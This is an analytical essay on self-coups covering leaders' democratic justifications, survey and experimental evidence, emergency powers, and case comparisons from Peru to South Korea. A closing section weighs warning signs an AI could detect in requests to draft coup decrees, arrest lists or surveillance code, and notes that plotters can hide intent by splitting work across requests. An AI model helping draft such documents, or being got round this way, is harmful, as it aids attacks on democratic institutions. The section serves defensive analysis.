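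They also report that democracy has since become a less common justification, falling from 75 percent of coups to 44 percent in 2010–14. That finding is much weaker because there were only nine coups in those five years, and if three more of them had cited democracy, there would have been no decline. One of the cases they use to illustrate it is also one that many scholars would not call a coup, the 2014 change of government in Ukraine, when parliament voted to remove President Viktor Yanukovych after he had fled the capital.

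These figures exclude self-coups because the definition Yukawa and colleagues use requires someone to unseat the sitting leader. Yukawa and colleagues also leave out failed coups, reasoning that the plotters rarely get a chance to explain themselves. A president can get on television more easily than a colonel can, and Serrano, Castillo and Yoon all explained themselves there before they failed.

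Presidents who carry out self-coups, like soldiers who stage coups, very likely avoid giving selfish reasons. Fujimori did not mention the Senate's inquiry into the Barrios Altos massacre when he closed the Senate. The trend over time may not carry over to self-coups, because presidents and soldiers face different pressures from abroad. In the forum on coups by Powell and colleagues, Mwita Chacha argues that the African Union has done something to stigmatise coups against sitting leaders but has paid little attention to leaders who hold on to power unconstitutionally. Such leaders have less need to reassure foreigners. But the Organization of American States did respond when Fujimori closed Congress, and he changed his plans.

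### Promised elections

Soldiers who take power have to explain both how they got there and why they should rule, as Grewal and Kureshi (2018) point out in *How to sell a coup*. An election is one way to do both. Using data on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, they found that soldiers who overthrow an elected government are less likely than other coup leaders to hold an election, though they might be expected to face the most pressure to do so. The exception is soldiers with ties to American military aid. Their two case studies fit this pattern. The officers who overthrew Nigeria's elected government in 1983 held no election, while Egypt, whose army receives a lot of American aid, held a presidential election within a year of its 2013 coup.

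This result helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found that most successful coups before 1990 put the new leader durably in power, and that most coups since then have led to competitive elections. Bermeo looked only at coups in democracies that came with a promise of elections, and found that few quickly led to competitive elections. Goemans and Marinov include coups against dictators, and it is easier to explain an election as the purpose of a coup when the coup removed a dictator.

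A self-coup against an elected congress has more in common with the overthrow of an elected government, so the discouraging record Bermeo describes is probably the better guide. But an elected president already has a claim to rule, at least until his term ends, so he may feel less need for a new vote. Fujimori promised to elect a new congress only after the United States had put its aid in doubt. This fits Grewal and Kureshi's finding about aid, though Fujimori was not a general and his is only one case.

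Holding the election does not prove that the promise was sincere. Asiedu argues in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* that courts in both countries recently turned military rulers into constitutional presidents by certifying their elections, without requiring genuine democracy. Saied, already the incumbent, gained much the same benefit from his tightly controlled re-election in 2024.

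### How many people would close the legislature

Since 2010 the AmericasBarometer, a regular survey of Latin America and the Caribbean, has included a yes-or-no question on whether a president may close the legislature and govern without it when a country faces "very difficult times". In 2021 fewer than half of respondents said yes in every country surveyed except El Salvador, according to *Tolerance for Executive Coups, 2021* (2021) by LAPOP, the research group that runs the survey, which put the question to people in 18 countries that year. El Salvador's President Bukele had brought soldiers into the legislature the year before. Peru had the next-highest share. Camacho, Cohen and colleagues (2023) note in *Describing and Understanding Changes in Democratic Attitudes in Latin America* that support for concentrating power in the executive, including by closing the legislature, rose across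 the region after the Covid-19 pandemic.

The question doesn't specify a president, party or danger, so the answers poorly predict how people will react to a real closure. Peruvians supported Fujimori's closure of Congress far more than Castillo's attempt. Answering yes also doesn't mean that someone has given up on democracy. Most of Fujimori's supporters wanted to replace the politicians in Congress, and he offered them a way to do it.

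### Do the claims persuade people?

Bor and Mazepus tested whether democratic language makes voters more willing to accept an attack on democracy. In the first week of November 2024, just before the presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a short mock news article about a state law. The law let the official in charge of elections appoint special commissioners in any county where fraud was suspected and order new elections. The researchers varied which party had passed the law and whether its spokesperson cited the party's mandate from voters, accused the other party of planning fraud, or declined to comment.

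People were more willing to support the law if their own party had passed it, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The justifications made almost no difference. The mandate added 0.004 and the accusation added 0.01, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 59 percent of readers could correctly identify the reason the article gave, and 56 percent could identify the party.

The researchers then ran a second experiment with about 2,000 people in Poland, using a plan to take control of public broadcasting. This time, anyone who couldn't identify the party behind the plan or the reason it gave had to reread the article before giving an opinion. The gap in support between a plan from the party people liked most and one from the party they liked least was 0.20. Accusing the other party of threatening democracy added 0.04 to support, and citing a mandate had no clear effect.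 Among the party's own supporters, the accusation added 0.08 and the mandate added 0.06. Neither reason changed its opponents' opinions.

These results are good evidence that a sentence about saving democracy changes few minds by itself, but they probably understate the effect of such language in a self-coup. Every version of the American article quoted an opposition senator and a non-partisan group attacking the law, whereas Fujimori had soldiers in the newsrooms on the first night. The survey also asked everyone about a bill "passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even people in the comparison group had read a reason for it. And both experiments concerned gradual changes to the rules, with no emergency to frighten anyone. However, Bor and Mazepus reasonably point out that people pay more attention to political arguments in a survey than they would at home, which could make the experiments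 overstate the effect.

A leader's audience includes officials as well as voters. A general deciding whether to send troops, or a minister deciding whether to sign the decree, may need a respectable reason much more than a party supporter does. The experiments did not test this.

The effect of party loyalty is easier to establish. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu surveyed 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans and measured their attitudes on scales from 0 to 100. In the comparison group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5, but willingness to support candidates of one's own party who engage in them averaged 52.5. Many people evidently dislike such practices but would still vote for a candidate of their own party who uses them.

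Some people who support a self-coup may not see a contradiction between it and democracy. Bor and Mazepus cite research suggesting that many voters regard whatever a popularly elected leader does as democratic. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes a study in Poland that explored the related idea that voters judge candidates by their own definitions of democracy. A Peruvian who thought that democracy meant doing what most people wanted could have supported Fujimori in good conscience.

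### The fear that opponents will strike first

*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and Adjodah 2023) offers an explanation for why voters might support backsliding even if they are neither indifferent to democracy nor confused. If two parties both prefer democracy but each suspects the other of planning to rig the next election, each has a reason to break the rules first. The paper calls this the "subversion dilemma", after the security dilemma in international relations, in which two states that want peace may attack out of fear.

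A survey of 1,973 Americans who identified with a party found that Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated how willing the other side was to undermine democracy, and to about the same degree. The people who suspected their opponents most were also the most willing to break democratic norms themselves. People willing to break those norms might simply assume that everyone else is too, so the researchers then ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they changed what people believed about the other side.

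The participants answered seven questions about the other party's commitment to democracy. After each answer, some of them learned what the other party's supporters had said in earlier surveys, which was usually more reassuring than they had guessed. Braley and colleagues report that those who saw this information became less suspicious of the other party, less willing to undermine democracy themselves, and less willing to vote for candidates who break democratic norms. A 2022 draft of the paper, *The Subversion Dilemma*, said only that they "may" become less willing to vote for such candidates.

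Two later studies support the main result. *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025) repeated the experiment in Germany, where people have several opposing parties to worry about. Correcting their beliefs lowered their willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, a slightly larger effect than in the original experiment. Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments, chosen from 252 submissions, and only six reduced support for undemocratic practices. The correction designed by Braley's team reduced it most, by 5.8 points from the average of 26.5. This test was not fully independent, because the people who submitted the treatments became co-authors.

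Other researchers have failed to find a dependable effect. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, reached that conclusion about both breaches of democratic norms and political violence. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, present three kinds of evidence:

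- In a panel of 9,810 people, beliefs about the other party varied so much over time that for many people a month would probably swamp the effect of any correction.
- Across 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies, the evidence that corrections work was weak.
- In new experiments with 2,846 Americans, changing what people believed about the other party had no consistent effect on their own support for undemocratic practices.

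In these experiments, some participants saw false figures that made the other party look worse than they had thought. They believed the figures but did not become more willing to break the rules themselves. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a leader can win support for a self-coup just by describing opponents as a threat to democracy.

Differences in sample size may explain part of the disagreement. Dias and colleagues divided a much smaller sample among several kinds of correction, so they could more easily have missed a modest effect. Voelkel and colleagues were not looking for a single online treatment with large and lasting results. The immediate effect is probably real under some conditions, but it is small, and beliefs this unstable are unlikely to explain much on their own.

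Fear may also be stronger outside a survey, where people draw on more than statistics. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that people judge ordinary supporters of a party by the conduct of its leaders and by dramatic events such as the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Leaders can add to the fear. Braley and colleagues think Republicans' suspicions probably come from Donald Trump's repeated claims that Democrats were trying to steal elections.

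The subversion dilemma fits some self-coups much better than others. It explains little about Peru in 1992, where Fujimori had no large party behind him and his supporters were angry with politicians of every kind. A collapsed economy, a guerrilla war and contempt for Congress explain his popularity well enough. In Tunisia, many people who welcomed the suspension of parliament distrusted Ennahda in particular, so fear of one party probably played some part, alongside the pandemic. The dilemma fits Estonia best, because democratic politicians there feared that the Veterans would abolish democracy once they won the presidency, and even the socialist August Rei helped Päts suppress them.

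## The procedural steps that recur and what they predict

Any leader can claim to be saving the constitution, so a leader's actions distinguish a self-coup from a lawful emergency better than that claim does. A president who only wants to deal with a flood or an invasion has little reason to lock parliament out. The same few steps recur from Germany in 1933 to South Korea in 2024, and large studies give some idea of how often governments misuse emergencies.

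### Eight cases compared

In the table, "tried" means the leader gave the order but failed to carry it out. "None applied" means the leader invoked no emergency power that required consultation.

| | Legislature closed or blocked | Reviewing body disabled or missing | Issuer could extend alone | Consultation skipped or faked | Rivals detained or barred | Issuer facing removal, defeat or prosecution | New assembly or referendum ratified it |
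|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1933 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Peru 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None applied | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Guatemala 1993 | Yes, for a week | Tried | On paper | None applied | Some | Possibly | Planned |
| Tunisia 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Some, then many | No | Yes |
| Peru 2022 | Tried | Tried | On paper | None applied | Tried | Yes | Planned |
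| South Korea 2024 | Tried | Tried | Yes | Yes | Tried | No | No |
| Estonia 1934 | After six months | After six months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine since 2022 | No | No | No | No | Some | No | No |

Ukraine is the only case in which the government neither obstructed the legislature nor disabled the reviewing body, and the only one in which the president needs someone else's consent to continue the emergency. The other columns distinguish the cases less clearly, because Ukraine has restricted some of Zelensky's rivals, and neither Saied nor Yoon was about to lose office when he acted.

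Estonia is the most worrying case in the table. Parliament was open when Päts declared the emergency on 12 March 1934, and it approved the emergency four days later. Anyone coding the case that week would have put "no" in the first two columns, as for Ukraine. But Päts was doing badly in an election campaign and had just arrested the people likely to beat him. A leader's personal stake is weak evidence in general, since most politicians want to stay in office, but here it was visible six months before the clearer signs.

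Several codings are debatable. Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, but Hitler's cabinet wanted it, and that cabinet faced an election within a week without a majority of its own. The Reichstag was already dissolved when the decree was issued, so "partly" refers to the exclusion of the Communist members in March. The decree and Yoon's martial law had no end date to extend, but they count as "yes" because they could continue without anyone's approval. Yoon is coded "no" for facing removal because no motion against him was pending, though the opposition had been impeaching his officials and he may have expected to be next.

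Pion-Berlin and colleagues report that Serrano of Guatemala was under investigation for corruption and feared it would lead to impeachment. The evidence that Fujimori faced a similar threat is the Senate's inquiry into Barrios Altos, which had not reached him. Prosecutors had accused Castillo, and Congress was about to vote on removing him. These three presidents and Yoon all had few seats in the legislature. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite the political scientist Gretchen Helmke, who argues that a self-coup becomes more likely when the stakes are high and a president cannot make a deal with the legislature, or wrongly believes that a deal is impossible.

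The last column mostly records which leaders succeeded. The four who stayed in power all obtained some kind of ratification, and the three who failed did not. Ratification therefore cannot help anyone judge an emergency on its first day, but a plan for it can. Fujimori, Serrano and Castillo all announced plans for a new constitution or a new kind of legislature at the outset, which leaders in lawful emergencies rarely do.

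The table cannot show how reliable any of these signs is, because it contains seven cases that most scholars would call self-coups or democratic breakdowns and only one lawful emergency, all chosen because they were already well known. Lawful emergencies can show some of the same signs. Lincoln used emergency powers for eleven weeks in the spring of 1861 while Congress was not in session, although he had summoned it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several governments, including those of Mauritius, Thailand and Serbia, suspended the sittings of their legislatures. A fair test would require coding hundreds of emergencies without knowing how they ended, and nobody seems to have done this for all seven questions.

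### How often governments declare emergencies and break the rules

States of emergency are common. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *State of Emergency*, count at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2019. Nine out of ten constitutions provide for them. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. Some governments use emergency powers almost routinely. The presidents of Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru, for example, issued 292 decrees under such powers between 2000 and 2010. Self-coups happen about twice a year worldwide, so the great majority of emergencies are unrelated to them.

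In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, ignored the constitution's limits while it lasted, or kept it going beyond the permitted time. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

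This measures compliance rather than harm. A government that overruns its deadline by a week while repairing flood damage has acted unlawfully, but one that jails its critics under a very permissive constitution may not have. This distinction probably helps explain the odd result that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. A second chamber could make abuse more tempting, but it also adds a rule that governments can break. The same problem affects another finding by Bjørnskov and colleagues. Among only 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, unlawful ones were more common in countries in recession and in countries whose constitutions list more grounds for declaring an emergency.

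In *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies than earlier periods of emergency rule would have suggested. They also found that the risk of unlawful behaviour was higher where the rule of law was better.

This need not mean that democracies became more dangerous than dictatorships in 2020. Democratic constitutions tend to set stricter conditions, and governments that had never expected to close schools and shops nationwide may have broken them in haste. Whatever the explanation, an unlawful emergency is a much weaker sign of a self-coup than a government's attack on the body that could end the emergency.

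### Do emergencies lead to democratic decline?

The best-known estimate comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That increase is relative. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, for example, the chance would be 3.5 percent under a state of emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without decline.

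The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes an earlier version of the two researchers' analysis, in which the figure was 59 percent. That version accounted for economic development, inequality and other factors, but it included only 54 cases of substantial decline, so coding a few cases differently could change the result considerably.

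The 2019 article also reported that 86 percent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. But about 80 percent of democracies break down once a sustained decline has begun, with or without a state of emergency, so the 86 percent figure is little evidence that emergencies make collapse more likely.

The cause of the emergency seems to matter a great deal. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democracy declined after emergencies over human-caused domestic events, but not after those over natural disasters. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with losses for democratic institutions, and those over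 natural disasters with gains. Emergencies over terrorism made no difference.

The gains are probably too large to be the effect of declaring an emergency. An emergency declared over a natural disaster was associated with a rise of 0.22 on a 0-to-1 democracy index, while a year with a natural disaster, with or without a declared emergency, was associated with a rise of only 0.013. The sample also includes dictatorships, which have more room to improve than the democracies that Lührmann and Rooney studied. The contrast between disasters and unrest is more credible than the size of the gains, because Peltz found much the same contrast in democracies alone.

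### Prediction and cause

These correlations can help to predict decline even if emergencies do not cause it. War and mass protest can damage a democracy directly and also prompt its government to declare an emergency. A leader who already plans to take over may declare one as part of the plan, as the leaked memo in Tunisia proposed. Fragile democracies may also declare emergencies more readily. In 2020, weak democracies that were poorly prepared for a pandemic were considerably more likely to declare an emergency than strong democracies or dictatorships were. In all three cases, decline would follow emergencies more often than by chance, and forbidding the declaration might change very little.

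Turkey shows why emergencies probably still help cause democratic decline. Erdoğan had been weakening the courts for years before soldiers tried to overthrow him in July 2016. Under the state of emergency that followed, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 and closed 1,500 civic groups, according to Good Authority. It could hardly have done this so quickly under ordinary law. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved a constitution that gave the president much more power.

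The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* recounts that Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions and created a separate "migration" emergency by ordinary law. From 2015 Hungary was under successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies, which often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. The institute compared Hungary with Turkey, Venezuela, India and South Korea, and concluded that emergencies speed up democratic decline that is already under way. That is plausible, but the institute chose all five countries from those where democracy had declined, so the comparison cannot show how often a similar emergency does no lasting damage.

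Some evidence suggests that the content of emergency powers matters. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency gives the executive substantially more power. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. Both findings are observational, and countries with independent courts usually have other strengths that could also explain the lower risk of abuse.

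van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, tried to deal with this problem by matching. He took 50 episodes in which an incumbent began to dismantle a democracy and looked for countries that resembled them in every institutional respect but one and did not decline. Across 21 such comparisons, lower ideological polarization consistently reduced the odds that a decline would begin. No single formal institution, including the courts and the legislature, had a comparable effect.

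Courts and legislatures may still be useful despite this result, because the design tests one institution at a time and institutions may work only in combination. The design also tests whether a leader starts to dismantle democracy, not whether soldiers obey when parliament is surrounded. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a better emergency clause alone would have saved democracy in Tunisia or Estonia.

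### Gradual takeovers often fail

Studies of democratic decline tend to start with countries where democracy declined, which makes takeovers look more successful than they are. *Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (Laebens 2023) starts with attempted takeovers instead. A case qualified if a democratically elected leader weakened both the institutions that check the executive and voters' ability to remove the leader. Examples include purging judges for the first and censorship or intimidation at elections for the second. Laebens used expert ratings to identify 33 possible episodes in democracies between 1989 and 2019. She then checked each against country reports, dropped ten in which the leader was not clearly the cause, and added three from other studies.

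Of the resulting 26 cases, four were still undecided in 2023. Among the other 22:

- six leaders took over the political system, in Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary, Nicaragua, Serbia and Benin
- eleven left office because they lost an election or reached a term limit
- five resigned, stepped down or were overthrown

Laebens judged that democracy had broken down in seven of the 22 cases, counting Bolivia, where the opposition took power with military support in 2019 and elections later resumed. Ten of the 16 leaders who had left office later faced criminal charges, so the attempts were risky for leaders too.

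The true rate of breakdown is probably lower still, because the expert ratings miss leaders who tried and failed. Later events could raise it, however. Laebens counts Donald Trump as a leader whom voters removed, but he returned to the presidency in 2025. Two of the four undecided cases have since moved in favor of electoral competition, with governing parties losing power in Poland in 2023 and in Senegal in 2024.

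These figures do not apply directly to self-coups. Laebens excludes Fujimori because he closed Congress all at once with the army's help, whereas a gradual takeover gives the opposition several elections to respond. Nine of the 26 leaders stayed for more than two terms, and five of those nine took over the system. Removing a leader early seems to help prevent a takeover, although leaders who stay that long may have been stronger from the start.

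### What makes a self-coup fail

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared the self-coups in their data that began in at least minimally democratic countries, and concluded that the armed forces decide the outcome. The military backed the presidents who closed the legislature in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru, but not those who failed in Indonesia, Ecuador and Gambia. El Salvador in 2020 is the exception, because Bukele backed down even though soldiers had accompanied him into the legislature.

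The pattern is strong, but the explanation is partly circular because officers often decide late and are more likely to abandon a president who is already losing. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the whole Supreme Court. The military withdrew its support and escorted him from the palace only after Congress had voted to depose him and he had refused to leave. In Guatemala, the army went along with Serrano for a week. Recording both cases as "no military support" is accurate only for the end of each crisis. In Gambia, the pressure came partly from abroad. Yahya Jammeh lost the 2016 election and refused to leave until neighbouring states sent troops in January 2017.

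Courts and legislatures matter mainly because they influence that late decision. A soldier ordered to clear a parliament may not know whether the order is lawful or whether other units will obey. A court ruling or parliamentary vote answers the legal question publicly, so every officer knows that the others have heard the same answer. In Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024, the legislature voted within hours, and soldiers could cite the vote as legal grounds for disobeying the president.

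This is why it matters so much whether a legislature can physically meet. A parliament usually needs a quorum in one place, while a court can rule from a private house as long as someone publishes the ruling. Fujimori's troops prevented a quorum in 1992, but Yoon's soldiers arrived too late to stop one.

There are too few cases to rank these causes, and an independent court, an assertive legislature and officers who respect the law are often found in the same country. The most defensible conclusion is that self-coups rarely fail quickly unless the military refuses to support them, and that courts and legislatures make refusal more likely if they act before officers have committed themselves.

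### The United States in 2020 and 2021

After losing the November 2020 election, President Trump claimed that fraud had robbed him of victory. Courts rejected his side's claims dozens of times. He pressed officials in Georgia and Arizona to change the results, the Justice Department to declare the vote irregular, and Vice President Mike Pence to set aside electoral votes when Congress counted them on 6 January 2021. That day he told a crowd in Washington to march to the Capitol. Thousands of people broke through police lines and stopped the count for several hours. Congress resumed the count that evening and confirmed Joe Biden's victory early on 7 January.

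Pion-Berlin and colleagues call this a failed self-coup. In their view, the riot meets every part of their definition, including coercion, because Trump summoned the crowd, knew it included armed extremists and wanted the count to stop. They add that rioters later told the authorities they had acted on his instructions.

The dispute is mostly about whether Trump used coercion. Naunihal Singh, a scholar of military coups, called the attack an insurrection and not a coup, because Trump did not order the armed forces to seize power for him. Trump's defenders point out that he also told the crowd to protest "peacefully and patriotically", a line that Pion-Berlin and colleagues do not discuss. The label fits if Trump was using the crowd as a force, but if he meant only to put pressure on Pence, the plan was an attempt to overturn an election that may have been illegal but lacked the force that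 separates a self-coup from other abuses of office.

No court has settled the matter. The House of Representatives impeached Trump for inciting insurrection, but the Senate acquitted him because only 57 senators voted to convict and 67 were needed. In 2023 federal prosecutors charged him with conspiring to overturn the election result, but not with insurrection, and they dropped the case after he won the 2024 election. The Cline Center first classified the riot as an attempted coup by dissidents, then changed this to an attempted self-coup in December 2022, after congressional investigators published more evidence about Trump's role.

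"Attempted self-coup" is a defensible description of the two months as a whole, but a less certain one of the riot alone. Either way, the episode differs from the eight cases in the table because Trump never issued an emergency decree. He came closest in December 2020, when someone drafted an order, which he did not sign, for the defence secretary to seize voting machines. The draft relied partly on an existing national emergency over foreign interference in elections.

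Military leaders had been wary of Trump for months. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, walked with him across a square near the White House from which police had just cleared protesters, and later apologised publicly for doing so. Trump considered using the Insurrection Act, an 1807 law that lets a president deploy soldiers inside the country, and the generals warned him that this could be politically damaging. On 12 January 2021 the Joint Chiefs reminded all service members that disrupting the constitutional process was illegal and that Biden would become president.

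Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that Trump's attempt to stay in power was bound to fail without the military. The American case supports this less strongly than they suggest, because Trump never ordered the armed forces to keep him in power, so nobody knows how every unit would have responded. By the time the National Guard helped clear the Capitol, judges had dismissed the lawsuits, state officials had refused to change the results, and Pence had announced he would not set aside any votes.

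## Warning signs an AI could detect in a request for help

A leader who plans a self-coup needs documents as well as soldiers. Somebody drafted an order to seize voting machines, which President Trump left unsigned in December 2020, and Kim Yong-hyun wrote the instructions that South Korea's finance minister received on the night martial law was declared. Many lawyers and officials now write with the help of AI systems, so an AI could be asked to help with some of these documents before the plan is carried out.

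The work could include:

- a legal opinion that an emergency article covers the plan, such as Saied's argument that he could suspend a parliament he had no power to dissolve
- the decree itself, which German officials in 1933 put together largely from older ones
- the address to the nation, like the one Castillo read out with shaking hands
- lists of people to arrest, dismiss or watch, such as the house-arrest list in the leaked Tunisian memo
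- orders to agencies, such as the one to cut off power and water to South Korean news organisations
- software that combines government records or tracks people's movements

Older cases offer less precedent for requests for software than for other kinds of help. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced the history of six AI systems in six countries in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, including licence-plate readers in the United States and a policing platform in China. They found features that make abuse easier in both democracies and dictatorships, such as the reuse of administrative records for policing and political punishment. A programmer who asks for help matching a benefits database to a vehicle register is doing a common job, but the same code could locate opposition politicians' cars. All six systems are tools for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so the study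 cannot show how often such requests are harmless.

### Where the signs appear

An AI can detect some warning signs from the wording of the request alone. These include an order telling police to keep members out of parliament, a clause that stops courts from hearing appeals, a decree with no end date, and a plan for a constituent assembly.

Other signs depend on facts that the user may leave out. An AI can tell little from a list of forty names for "preventive detention" without knowing whether the people on it are bomb-makers or members of parliament. It could have compared Saied's measures with Article 80 of Tunisia's constitution, but it would also have needed to know that the Constitutional Court had never opened. An AI would also have to look beyond the request to learn whether the danger is real and whether the leader has just lost an election.

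Many warning signs disappear when the work is split across separate requests. One aide asks for a summary of emergency law, another for a decree template, and a third for a script that matches names to addresses. Sania and colleagues describe a similar problem in government software, where responsibility is so divided among agencies and companies that nobody is accountable for the whole system. Justice Cármen Lúcia's *Introdução ao Voto na AP 2668* (2025), from the Brazilian Supreme Court's trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, similarly describes a coup as a chain of actions whose appearance hides their purpose, each with an explanation ready.

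### The signs in order of strength

| Sign | Where it appears | If the work is split up |
|---|---|---|
| **Very strong:** the legislature cannot meet | Orders to police, guards or the treasury | Visible only in those orders |
| **Strong:** courts or another reviewing body cannot act | A clause in the decree | Visible in that clause |
| **Strong:** legislators, judges or election officials are on an arrest list | The list, if the AI can identify the names | Easy to hide |
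| **Strong but rare:** someone invents or backdates a consultation | Minutes or a signature page | Visible if the user gives the real date |
| **Fairly strong:** the plan includes a new constitution or legislature | The decree or the address | Easy to hide |
| **Moderate:** the issuer can extend the measure alone | The decree | Visible in that clause |
| **Weak to moderate:** the issuer faces defeat, removal or prosecution | Outside facts | Usually hidden |
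| **Weak:** an internal enemy threatens the state | The address | Visible, but common |

This ranking is a judgment based on a few well-known cases. The gap between the top and bottom is much more certain than the order in the middle.

A sign's usefulness depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in self-coups than in lawful emergencies. Lawful governments rarely stop parliament from meeting or judges from ruling, so these are stronger signs than talk of internal enemies, which lawful governments often use too.

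Plotters also need to block review more than they need hostile language. A speechwriter can delete the word "traitors" and lose nothing, but if parliament stays open, it may vote to end the measure, as South Korea's did within hours. Plotters can leave the clause that blocks review out of the decree, but then they have to put it in another document or give the order by telephone.

An AI that checked for blocked review would still have missed the Reichstag Fire Decree and the first six months of Päts's self-coup. Raithel and Strenge argue that the decree looked legal because it kept to familiar forms.

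### The draft decree in Anderson Torres's house

Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019, lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points, after telling voters for more than a year that the voting machines were unreliable. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Two days later, as Rappler reported, police searched the home of Bolsonaro's former justice minister, Anderson Torres, and found a draft decree that would have imposed a "state of defence" on the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections.

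A state of defence is the milder of the two emergency regimes in Brazil's constitution. Under Article 136, a president may declare one in specific places when serious and imminent institutional instability, or a major natural disaster, threatens public order. The president must first consult two advisory councils, then send the decree to Congress within 24 hours. Congress must keep sitting and decides by an absolute majority whether to approve the decree. If Congress rejects it, the state of defence ends at once.

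The legal news site Conjur published the draft, *Decreto* (2022), which has eight articles and a signature line for Bolsonaro. Much of it looks careful. The state of defence would last 30 days, renewable once, as the constitution allows. Detention could not exceed ten days without a judge's permission, and nobody could hold a prisoner incommunicado. A commission would examine the election and report to the president, the heads of both houses of Congress and the heads of the two highest courts.

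The most revealing clause is in Article 3, just before the protections for prisoners. For as long as the state of defence lasts, it suspends any court ruling meant to stop or delay the commission's work. Nothing in Article 136 of the constitution gives a president this power. An AI could notice the clause without knowing anything about Brazilian politics, because no lawful emergency requires a government to cancel in advance every judgment against it.

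The commission's membership is almost as clear a warning sign, because the executive would hold 12 of the 17 seats. Eight members, including the chair, would come from the Defence Ministry, two would be federal police experts, and the government's legal and comptroller's offices would supply one each. The chair would also carry out the emergency measures, including arrests for crimes against the state, and control entry to the electoral court. The Brazilian Report (2023) pointed out that this would let the chair keep the justices out of their own building.

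Some changes are harder to spot. The constitution requires a judge to release anyone whose arrest is illegal, but in the draft the judge "may" do so if someone proves the illegality. The draft also defines the court's "headquarters" as every place that handled documents or voting data from the presidential election, at home or abroad, so a measure for one building could apply to much of the country. It also allows access to the judges' calls and messages from a period that had already ended, which would help someone looking for material against the judges but do little to restore order.

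### What the draft left out

The draft does not provide for annulling the election or even mention Lula. It sets up a commission to write a report but does not specify what should happen afterwards. It also does not mention Congress, the one body that could have ended the state of defence within days by rejecting the decree. This omission would not have removed the duty to consult Congress.

The draft does not specify who would be president after 1 January 2023, when Lula was due to take office. It refers in the past tense to the certification of his victory on 12 December, so someone probably wrote or revised this version on or after that date. A thirty-day period starting then would have kept the military in charge of the electoral court past the inauguration.

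The title presents the judges' abuse of power as fact, but the draft contains no evidence of it. The worst disorder in Brasília that December came from Bolsonaro's own supporters, who burned vehicles and tried to storm the federal police headquarters.

An AI working from the draft alone would therefore have noticed the clause on court rulings and the prospective military majority on the commission. It could have recognised that the signatory had just lost the election only if it knew the result and the user had left the signatory's name in. The strongest sign in the table, a legislature that cannot meet, was missing.

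The document also shows how harmless a fragment can look. Article 6 invites observers from the bar association, the United Nations and the Organization of American States, and a drafter asks in a note underneath whether to keep the provision. Given only that article, an AI would probably have recommended keeping the observers.

### What the courts found

Bolsonaro's lawyers objected that the draft was apocryphal, but the electoral court unanimously accepted it as evidence in a case about his campaign, according to Congresso em Foco. In June 2023 the court barred him from office until 2030, mainly over a meeting where he had attacked the voting system in front of foreign ambassadors.

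The criminal case went to the Supreme Court. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Termo de Assentada* (2025), the record of a June 2025 hearing, sets Torres's account against that of General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, who commanded the army until 30 December 2022. Torres called the document "the Google draft" because anyone could find it online. He said it had arrived at his ministry in an envelope, gone home with him in a folder and ended up among papers to throw away. He denied writing it and said it was full of mistakes, including the court's name. Article 2 does get the name wrong, but the error doesn't show who wrote the document.

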